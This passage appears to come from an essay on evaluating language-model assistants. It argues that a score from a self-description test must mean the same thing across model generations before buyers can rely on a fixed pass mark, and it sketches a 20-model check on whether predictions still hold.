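Secrecy isn't enough if the score's meaning changes. *Validity Without Ground Truth* points out that repeating a test on one model is easy, but reliability for language models also has to include stability across versions. Suppose a score of .90 corresponds to a loss of 5 percentage points in this year's assistants and 15 points in next year's, because developers have made self-descriptions more uniform. The correlation could be .50 in both years, so the score would still rank models within a generation, but a pass mark of .90 would no longer protect buyers. They can skip a new validation study only if the score is invariant across generations, meaning that the same value corresponds to the same expected retention.

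Checking this takes much less work than the original study. When a new generation appears, researchers can give 20 of its models only the scoring test and the commitment test, then compare their retention with predictions from the original results. If individual predictions typically miss by 8 points, the average error over 20 independent models has a margin of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect the 10-point shift in the example. Twenty models are too few to show whether the correlation has changed, so researchers would have to pool several generations to test that. If the predictions fail with every new generation, the objection is right, and buyers would do better to test each new assistant's commitments directly.
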